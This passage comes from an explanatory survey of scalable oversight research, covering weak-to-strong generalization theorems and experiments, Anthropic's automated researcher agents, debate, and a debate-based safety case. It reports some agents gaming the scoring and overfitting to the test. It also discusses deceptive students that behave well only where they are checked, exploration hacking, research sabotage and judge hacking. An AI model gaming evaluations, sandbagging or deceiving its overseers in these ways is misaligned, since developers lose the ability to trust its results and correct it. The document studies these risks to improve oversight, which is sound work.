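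The researchers knew of a more basic problem than any of these, which was how developers could tell that a model had generalized as intended when they had no correct answers to test it on. When an audience member asked about this during the talk, Burns suggested checking whether several very different ways of generalizing fit the labels equally well, in which case nobody should trust the result. He said that this was mostly future work.

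Leike said that relying on the method for questions nobody can check was a "leap of faith on generalization" and that he was not a fan of taking it. A superhuman model would probably know when people were taking that leap, and that would be a natural moment for it to turn on them. He preferred to combine the method with others. For example, people could judge some debates, and a strong model could learn from their verdicts to judge new ones. Developers could also use a weak-to-strong model to check a system they had trained in another way.

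The team wanted to align models trained with up to 10,000 times as much effective computation as human-level ones. Leike roughly guessed that plain weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10 of this gap, and that people's ability to judge work they couldn't produce might cover another factor of 10 to 100. Debate, amplification and other techniques would have to cover the rest.

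## Why strong models surpass weak teachers, and when they do not

Theorists have since tried to explain where the improvement that Burns and colleagues found comes from, and so when to expect none.

EleutherAI suggests that the weak teacher's labels push the student towards the teacher's flawed rules, while the student's earlier training pushes it towards the correct concept.

### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

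Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a precise version of this for tasks in which a model predicts a number. They keep the student's internal representation of the data fixed and train only a final layer, which turns that representation into a prediction. Under the conditions explained below:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

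A model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

Suppose two identical flats each rent for $1,000 a month. The teacher predicts $1,200 for one and $600 for the other because the lighting in their photographs differs. The student's representation leaves out lighting, so it must predict the same rent for both, and $900 fits the teacher's labels best. Measured in hundreds of dollars, the teacher's mean squared error is (2² + 4²)/2 = 10, and the misfit between student and teacher is (3² + 3²)/2 = 9. The student's error is 1, which equals the teacher's error minus the misfit.

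If the teacher instead predicts $800 for both flats, the student can copy those predictions exactly. The misfit is then zero, and the student makes the same error as the teacher. Training on weak labels removes only the mistakes that the student can't reproduce.

The proof treats each set of predictions as a point and uses Pythagoras's theorem. Training moves the student to the reachable point nearest the teacher. The proof assumes that the truth is also reachable and that the reachable points form a convex set, which means that the student can reach every point on a straight line between any two of them. The angle at the student's point between the line to the teacher and the line to the truth must then be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the teacher, but the student is already as close as it can get. The squared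 distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the squared distance from student to teacher plus the squared distance from student to truth.

A developer can measure the misfit without any correct answers, which makes the result attractive for oversight. But the guarantee assumes that the student can represent the true answers, and nobody can check that without knowing them. If the best possible student would still have an error of ε, the bound loosens by an amount proportional to √ε, so making ε 100 times smaller makes this term only 10 times smaller.

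Charikar and colleagues tested the idea on predicting properties of molecules. On one dataset, they trained the same strong model on labels from eight small teachers. Subtracting the misfit from the teacher's error gave predicted student errors of 0.90 to 1.20, while the actual errors ranged from 1.07 to 1.24. The student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error. However, all eight students' errors exceeded the upper bound given by the simple inequality, by 0.04 to 0.17, so its conditions held only approximately. Choosing a teacher this way also requires correct labels to measure each teacher's error.

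Disagreeing with the teacher can also make a student less accurate. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the student had the worse representation, the accuracy the student lost matched its misfit, or disagreement with the teacher. The same happened without a swap when both models had little data to learn their representations from, because the larger model then learned the worse representation.

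Most of Burns and colleagues' tasks asked for a choice between answers, which this theorem doesn't cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it beyond squared error to classification, but only for an unusual training method. The student averages the outputs of many final layers, 100 in some experiments, and training measures its distance from the teacher in the reverse of the usual direction. The direction matters because the usual measure of distance between probabilities isn't symmetric. For example, the distance from 90% to 50% is 0.37, but from 50% to 90% it is 0.51. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that ordinary fine-tuning will work.

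### Drawing out what the student already knows

These theorems take the student's representation as given. Two papers from May 2026 examine how training changes a student and what the student must have learned beforehand.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a small neural network that learns to score answers. The correct score depends on certain features of an answer, which the network represents as directions in a space. Pretraining, the general training that comes before fine-tuning, has narrowed each feature to a small part of that space but has not identified its exact direction. For example, a model might have learned many ways in which answers differ in tone, but not which of them people reward. Awano and Suzuki prove that labels from a specialised weak teacher can be enough for the network to find the right direction.

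In their simulation, the space had 1,024 dimensions, and pretraining had narrowed the search to 128. After 10,000 training steps, the neurons that learned the target feature reached an alignment of about 0.95 with it, where 1 is perfect. Neurons for a different task stayed almost perfectly aligned with their own feature. With ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels, the target neurons had still not converged after 20 million steps, and many neurons for the other task had drifted towards the target feature.

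Much of the weak-to-strong method's advantage in this comparison comes from how it selected examples and transformed the teacher's scores. It drew its examples mostly from the relevant part of the space, whereas ordinary fine-tuning used examples from the whole space. The comparison therefore doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones.

The teacher's errors and the share of off-topic training examples also limit how closely the theory can guarantee that the student will align with the target feature. In this theory, the student surpasses its teacher by learning the teacher's speciality while keeping other abilities that the teacher lacks. That is a weaker claim than Burns and colleagues' finding that students outperformed their teachers at the same task.

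The theory implies that weak labels will fail if pretraining hasn't narrowed the search, if the teacher is too inaccurate, or if too many examples come from other tasks. It may also explain why generative fine-tuning helped with reward modelling, since training on chatbot conversations could focus the student on the relevant features. Awano and Suzuki warn that this extra training could also pull neurons away from other tasks. They analyse only the first layer of a two-layer network, so they don't show that the final scores would be accurate.

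### How much pretraining the student needs

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify pretraining as the main condition for a student to surpass its weak teacher. In their model, the student searches for one correct direction. If it starts from a random direction and the task is hard enough, it learns almost nothing in the available time, even from correct labels. The pull towards the correct direction outweighs the teacher's bias if pretraining brings the student close enough to that direction.

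The student's error then falls towards a floor of:

7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

Here φ is the teacher's bias, μ is the strength of the pull towards the truth, δ sets the size of each training step, and G reflects how noisy the steps are. Doubling the teacher's bias quadruples the second term. More training can't remove this floor, and in simulations very long training brought the student back towards the teacher's level. The proof covers only students that start within a few degrees of the correct direction, but in simulations students succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away.

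Yao and colleagues therefore expect failure when pretraining is too short or unrelated to the task, when the teacher is too biased, or when the training steps are too large. To test the effect of pretraining, they used 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. Teachers with about a billion parameters supplied the labels, and the task was to predict which of two answers was more helpful or more harmless.

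Students trained from roughly the first 15 checkpoints of Pythia failed to surpass their teacher. Students from later checkpoints did better, until their results levelled off and began to fluctuate. This is good evidence that size alone isn't enough, because every checkpoint of a model had the same number of parameters. It is weaker evidence for the particular mechanism in the theory, because an early checkpoint of a large model may be less capable than a fully trained small model, and so not yet a strong student.

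Yao and colleagues also measured how easily a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from each copy's internal activations. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, this measure accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' performance. Some link is expected, because the students were themselves linear classifiers trained on those activations. The researchers acknowledge that weak-to-strong generalization can arise without pretraining in other theories, and they limit their claim to language models.

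### Other models, other data

EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment in 2024 with openly available models. Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B on 25 language datasets. Every model scored almost perfectly on four of these, so there was no gap to recover. The student surpassed its teacher on the other 21, so the effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's models.

Attempts to strengthen the effect mostly failed. EleutherAI used the trained student to relabel its own data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, but this brought no consistent gain. Dropping the 10% of examples whose labels conflicted most with the student's internal activations gave worse results than plain training. The confidence loss, which had worked well for Burns and colleagues, beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.135).

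EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Its students may instead have been too close in size to their teachers for the confidence loss to matter, since Burns and colleagues saw the largest benefit with much larger students. Either way, a developer couldn't have known in advance which method would help on which dataset.

Weak labels are especially risky when the teacher relies on a misleading pattern. Suppose most complaint emails are long and most compliment emails are short, and the teacher learns to judge emails by their length. Its labels will be mostly right, but it will mark short complaints as compliments. A student that can measure length may learn the same rule. If short complaints make up 5% of the emails, the student could get all of them wrong and still be 95% accurate.

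*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds that the student's gain depends on how common exceptions to the spurious correlation are in the teacher's and student's data, and on how similar the two models are. In safety-critical uses, the rare exceptions may matter most. The paper proposes retraining based on confidence, which doesn't require identifying the exceptions first. This substantially improved the gains when either dataset contained few exceptions.

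The student may also face harder questions than its teacher trained on. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained small models on easy questions and had them label hard ones for a larger student. They used a group of teachers instead of one, and trained each new member more heavily on the parts of answers that earlier members had got wrong.

More accurate members get a larger vote. If ε is a member's error rate and ε₀ is the rate before this training, the vote is log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(ε₀/(1 − ε₀)). When ε₀ is 40%, a member with an error rate of 20% gets a vote of 0.98, and one with 30% gets 0.44.

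On hard questions from a different dataset, the group of teachers improved by up to 6%, but this improved its student by at most 2.28%. Agrawal and colleagues use hard questions as a substitute for superhuman ones, which have no answer key.

The students in these experiments make mistakes, but none has a reason to misbehave. In the example of the flats, a student that predicts $1,500 and $300 has the same misfit as the honest one, (3² + 3²)/2 = 9, but its error is 37 instead of 1, so the misfit alone wouldn't reveal the difference. The theorem rules this student out because it assumes that training finds the closest fit within a set that excludes such predictions. A deceptive student could be even harder to notice if it followed the teacher's labels wherever the teacher could check and behaved differently elsewhere. Evidence about honest students gives little reason for confidence in that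 case.

### Using debate to produce better labels

If students inherit some of their teachers' mistakes, developers could try to improve the labels before training. Leike had suggested training a strong model on people's verdicts on debates. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes a version in which a weak model judges the debates instead.

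For each proposed answer to a science question, one model argues that it is right and another that it is wrong. They respond to each other for a fixed number of rounds. The weak teacher reads both sides' final explanations and decides whether the answer is correct. The strong student then trains on these judgments instead of labels the teacher produced without the debate.

Letting the proposer answer its critic may help weak teachers. In the mathematics experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, it helped a deliberately weakened judge, but preliminary trials showed no advantage with the normal judge.

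More accurate labels might not produce a better student. Burns and colleagues found that students recover from random mistakes much more easily than from predictable ones. If debate removes a teacher's careless errors but one style of argument still consistently sways it, the remaining errors may be easier for the student to learn. A full test would therefore measure the student's accuracy as well as the teacher's.

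### Nine AI agents and one score

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a much larger search for better weak-to-strong methods, with technical details in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, each in its own workspace. They could propose ideas, train models, and share findings and code with each other. After 800 hours of combined work, they reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

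The agents did better when each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as studying the student's internal activations or changing the weight of training examples. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human score. They also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. When they could choose their own steps, they often tested an idea with a small experiment before running a long one.

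Several of their methods combined the weak labels with what the student already seemed to know. One kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched the structure of the student's internal representation, and reached 0.75. This fits the idea that weak labels draw out existing knowledge, though EleutherAI had found no benefit from similar filtering on other tasks.

The agents had several advantages over the researchers. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would spend 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. More importantly, the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. Some agents also gamed the scoring, and Anthropic disqualified the entries where it detected this.

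Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97 result. The researchers applied the two best methods to mathematics and coding, adjusting the methods' settings but not their design.

| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best | Not stated | 0.75 | Harmful |

Even 0.47 was twice the best human-tuned result on coding. The second method failed there because it relied heavily on the student's judgements before training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics.

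Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its normal training system and data about which answers people find helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had reached a PGR of 0.78, so Anthropic apparently didn't run this test on the method that scored 0.97.

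The method treats the student's initial prediction and the teacher's label as two pieces of evidence. Suppose the student assigns a 70% probability to answer A being better, but the teacher labels B as better, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on such questions. The probability that A is better is then 0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or 61%, so the method chooses A despite the teacher's label. If the student's initial probability for A is only 52%, the result is 42%, and the method keeps the teacher's label.

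Something like the second case happened with Sonnet 4. Its initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out those preferences well enough, because they had the model choose A or B without reasoning first. They may be right, but they didn't test this explanation or any other method on the production model.

### Recovery without an answer key

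The student that reached 0.97 never saw the correct labels, but the agents' search depended on them because the agents used scores calculated from those labels to decide which ideas to keep. A supervisor would have no such scores for questions that nobody can answer.

The high recovery is therefore evidence on a narrower question than the one Burns and colleagues asked. It shows that good methods exist for this pair of models, and that agents can find them when they have a reliable measure of success. It doesn't show how to choose a method without that measure. EleutherAI, whose own results were mixed, similarly argues that developers need a check more reliable than ordinary human supervision to confirm that a model has generalized as they intended.

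Anthropic suggests that a method that works on tasks with known answers might also work on tasks without them. Developers could, for instance, use it to train agents to judge research proposals. This would work if one method succeeded across many tasks and models without further adjustment. So far, the best method's recovery fell by half from mathematics to coding, and the only method tried on a production model made no measurable difference. A developer using either method on questions nobody could answer could not have told from the training labels which of these results to expect.

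## What tests on current models can show about superhuman AI

Researchers can test debate, amplification and weak-to-strong training only with today's models and on questions with known answers. When such a test gives a poor result, researchers disagree about whether the scheme failed or the test was too weak.

### When a failed test counts

Defenders of debate point out that its central claim concerns skilled debaters, so the failures of weak ones don't refute it. In the same way, a chess position can be winning even if a beginner loses from it. When GPT-4's debates helped judges no more than its consultancies did, Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 couldn't yet argue or deceive as well as a person, or that they hadn't put enough work into its prompt. Guan and Hou likewise wrote that their failure to train prover-estimator debate didn't refute it. One defence of Ought's experiments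 was that Ought chose very hard tasks, on which success would have supported a safety argument but failure would have proved little.

Critics answer that if defenders blame every failure on weak models, nobody can test the claim about strong play until strong models exist. By then, developers may already be relying on it.

The defenders' position can be consistent, because some experiments provide much stronger evidence when they succeed than when they fail. Suppose a researcher thinks debate has a 50% chance of working, and runs a hard experiment that has a 20% chance of succeeding if debate works and a 1% chance if it doesn't. A success would raise the researcher's confidence that debate works to 95%, while a failure would lower it only to 45%.

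This holds only if success is hard to achieve in any other way. In the hidden-text experiments, success was fairly easy because judges gained a lot just from seeing quotations from both sides. If the chance of success is 90% when debate works as the theory describes and 70% when it doesn't, a success raises confidence only from 50% to 56%, while a failure cuts it to 25%. Defenders of debate who count success on an easy test as strong support can't dismiss a failure on it as uninformative.

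An excuse is also more credible if it leads to a prediction. If Michael and colleagues' excuse was right, better model debaters would help judges more, and GPT-4-Turbo did the following year. Ought predicted that larger trees, more varied evidence and different instructions would improve its results on judging arguments, but it ended the experiments without finding out whether they did.

### How many debates it takes to see a rare fault

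In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving wrote that experiments since 2020 had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments. An experiment's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists.

Suppose a dishonest debater wins with an obfuscated argument in 2% of debates. The chance that this happens at least once in n debates is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. For 28 debates, that is only 43%. The number of debates researchers need depends on what they hope to see:

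| Goal | Debates needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance that the fault occurs at least once | 149 |
| A 95% chance of recognising it at least once, if researchers notice half the cases | 299 |
| An 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 84% to 82% | About 5,500 in each group |

Michael and colleagues' 154 debates between people were just enough for the first goal, but they would have contained only about three obfuscated arguments among roughly 25 wrong verdicts. The researchers classified 4% of the failed debates, or about one, as hard to follow even for an attentive judge. That label doesn't show whether the debater had hidden a flaw or just written badly.

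Running more debates of the same kind can't reveal a fault if their design leaves no room for it to appear. A debate that one sentence from a story can settle won't contain a thousand-step argument. Jacob Pfau suggested a more suitable test, in which the debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another. They can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about what makes a proof natural or standard. People learn this from experience, and it is hard to spell out in steps.

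Barnes proposed holding fewer debates, with well-informed and well-trained judges who engage deeply, and testing whether they reach the right answer "with very high reliability". A study that aims only to beat a baseline by a significant margin needs many debates, so each one gets few resources and is shallow. Irving agreed that a high standard had set the 2019 and 2020 debates apart from some later work.

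A high standard makes a method easier to refute. If judges are right 99% of the time, they have only about a 0.1% chance of making three or more mistakes in 20 debates. Confirming the standard takes far longer, because establishing it with 95% confidence requires at least 299 correct verdicts in a row. Michael and colleagues' two best judges were right in all 36 of the debates they judged between them. That record is compatible with an error rate of up to 8%, even before allowing for the researchers having picked out these two judges afterwards.

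### Which failures will fade

Some failures in early experiments should become rarer as models improve. GPT-4 repeated quotations and missed useful evidence, and better models make these mistakes less often. New rules can fix other mistakes. For example, Michael and colleagues suggested that judges who change their minds should have to wait another round before deciding.

But the same improvement helps dishonest debaters. GPT-4 was bad at lying, so as a consultant it misled judges less often than human consultants did. As models get better at lying, a method that looked safe because of this weakness will look less safe.

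Judge hacking is more likely to persist or grow, because it depends on the judge's weaknesses, which remain when the debaters improve. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied self-play before model judges that had no reference answers. According to Zhou, the gap between how convincing answers are and how correct they are can be at most 1 − accuracy. The limit is five percentage points for a model that is right 95% of the time and 60 points for one that is right 40% of the time. Tests on questions that models usually get right can therefore show only a little judge hacking, even if much more would occur on the questions that most need oversight.

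Human biases won't fade just because the debaters improve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats people's tendency to favour what they already believe as a challenge for scalable oversight in general. Michael and colleagues' experiment didn't test this, because its judges almost always began undecided, but it did find that judges were overconfident. When judges in the human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is more encouraging, because many of its participants started with false beliefs and still improved.

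### From a small gap to a large one

Suppose one in every 10,000 misleading arguments would fool a particular judge. A debater who can think of ten misleading arguments has about a 0.1% chance of finding one that works, while a debater who can search through 100,000 will almost certainly find one. Near-perfect results against the weaker debater are therefore almost no evidence of how well the same judge would do against the stronger one.

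The judge may also be less capable than debate requires. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain capability threshold. If harder subjects raise that threshold, debate could work for a slightly superhuman system but fail for a much stronger one under the same rules.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a DeepMind paper, notes that its judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, whereas people and superhuman systems may differ in ways that lead to other kinds of failure. It also suggests that each generation of models might judge the next, so the gap between judge and debaters need not be large at any step. This is a plausible way to develop AI, but every step must succeed, as in the chains of supervisors that Engels and colleagues studied. A judge from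 the previous generation may also share blind spots with the model it supervises.

### A safety case and its assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate. Its example is a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results.

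The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It runs for perhaps 12 hours, does one or two weeks' worth of human work and sends back a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. They train the agent through debate both before and during use, and accept a paper only if it passes several debates about whether it is sound.

The argument is that training teaches the agent to play the debate game well, playing well means being honest most of the time, the agent stays honest in use, and a few errors can't do serious harm. Each part rests on assumptions:

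| Assumption | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training settles down | It did in one mathematics experiment, but small models trained on prover-estimator debate barely learned |
| It settles close to the best possible play | Untested |
| Debaters don't hold back winning strategies | No reliable test exists |
| Obfuscated arguments don't win | Proved for prover-estimator debate under its assumptions, but untested in practice |
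| Most research questions have stable arguments, which small errors can't overturn | Untested |
| Judges have no serious systematic errors | Partly tested on stories and factual claims, but not on AI research |
| Continued training keeps the agent honest in use | Untested |
| Sabotage takes many bad actions | Depends on the particular setting |

The mathematics experiment shows the limits of testing the first two assumptions. The DeepMind team matched each player against versions of its opponent from slightly earlier and later in training. After about 40% of the training, neither player was clearly still improving. This is good evidence that training had settled, but it can't show that play was close to the best possible, because the matches would not reveal a winning lie that neither player ever tried.

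A debater might also avoid such a strategy on purpose. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model avoids trying something that would earn a high reward so that training doesn't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Researchers could also train a model to hold back and check whether their methods detect it. Both tests are possible now, but neither would show what a more capable model could hide.

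Current tests also can't compare debate with the standard Buhl and colleagues set for success. By that standard, the outcome of a debate should match what judges would conclude after hearing every possible argument and counterargument. Nobody can run that process on a real research question, so nobody can check that it reaches the truth. It could fail if a debater changed the meaning of a word between parts of an argument, since each judge would see only one part. Cross-examination would catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

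Researchers can test human judgement on questions whose right answers are known. On other questions, they can check judges for known biases, but not for biases that nobody has noticed. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

An example illustrates the last assumption. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.5% of its actions are bad on average, and sabotage requires 20 bad actions in one run. About five bad actions per run would be too few, but the same average allows 500 over 100 runs, and the agent could behave well in 99 runs and take all 500 in the other. The argument therefore depends on continued training to keep the error rate low within each run.

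Even a completely honest agent might not be safe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debate can lead a judge to the right verdict while also influencing how the judge interprets the evidence or decides later questions. For example, a research agent might report only true results but choose the ones that persuade its developers to abandon a useful safety project. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk from statements that are technically true but misleading, and they conclude that the safety case isn't strong with current techniques.

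### Proofs that most experts couldn't check

Researchers can use mathematics to test oversight on work that is already beyond most experts. AI systems have proved hundreds of results that the proof checker Lean has verified, so researchers can reliably grade an overseer's judgments of arguments that few people can follow.

Researchers could take a proof written in ordinary mathematical language, check a formal version of it in Lean, and make a second copy with one false step. Two debaters would then argue about whether a given copy is sound. The judge would be a mathematician from another field who can read everything but can't check the proof alone. No published debate experiment appears to have done this with human judges. Arcadia Alignment's tests included formal proofs, but the problems were competition-style and the judges were models.

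This would also improve on the DeepMind experiment, in which the judge had to decide whether a final answer was right. A flawed solution can still reach the right answer, so a judge who found a mistake might have to solve the whole problem. If the judge is instead asked whether a proof is sound, finding one false step is enough to show that it isn't. That is much closer to the debates that Irving and colleagues imagined in 2018.

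Researchers would have to use Lean carefully. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had compiled, because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result without proving it. It also reports that when models translated problems into Lean for a 2025 benchmark, an automated check of meaning rejected most of the translations that Lean had accepted. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) adds that a proof search can fail even when the answer is right, because the answer was badly translated or was too hard for the prover to settle in the time available. Someone would therefore need to confirm the errors in the false proofs used in such a test.

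Debate would also have to compete with simpler methods. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to supervise models that check proofs in ordinary language. If such a checker caught as many errors as a judge who had heard a debate, debate would add nothing in mathematics.

A good result would show that debate can help a judge follow reasoning far beyond their own, but it wouldn't show that people can judge disputes about values or messy evidence. A bad result would count against the original form of debate more than against the newer protocols, which aren't claimed to handle long proofs.

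### Results that would count against each scheme

Supporters and critics would need to agree on the models, the judges and the definition of failure before an experiment begins. Some predictions are already specific enough to test.

In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael emphasises the finding that judges become more accurate as debaters get stronger. It would count heavily against debate if judges instead became less accurate over several increases in debater strength, provided the debaters were evenly matched and free to agree, and the judge could follow the subject. It would be equally damaging if trained debaters regularly won with obfuscated arguments that experts knew to be wrong. Arcadia Alignment says that if debate training can't improve answers on tasks with checkable answers, it "almost certainly won't" on vaguer ones. So far it has improved answers on checkable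 tasks, though only by about two percentage points in the DeepMind experiment.

Researchers could test Ought's prediction about larger trees in amplification by giving a person 1, 4, 16 and then 64 copies of a model and checking whether the answers improve. If the answers to an important kind of question stopped improving early, and the same thing happened with the next generation of models, amplification could not be used to train a better model on those questions. A single failure would be weaker evidence, because the person might have split the questions badly.

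Tests of weak-to-strong training should use labels from people whose systematic mistakes the researchers already know, since human errors may be easier for a model to copy than a small model's errors. If larger students reproduced more of those mistakes and were no more accurate than the people who labelled the data, that would count against the method. Researchers could also choose one method and its settings in advance, then apply it without changes to ten new tasks, including some whose answers don't appear in the model's training text. If it failed on most of them, developers would have little reason to trust it on a question nobody can answer.
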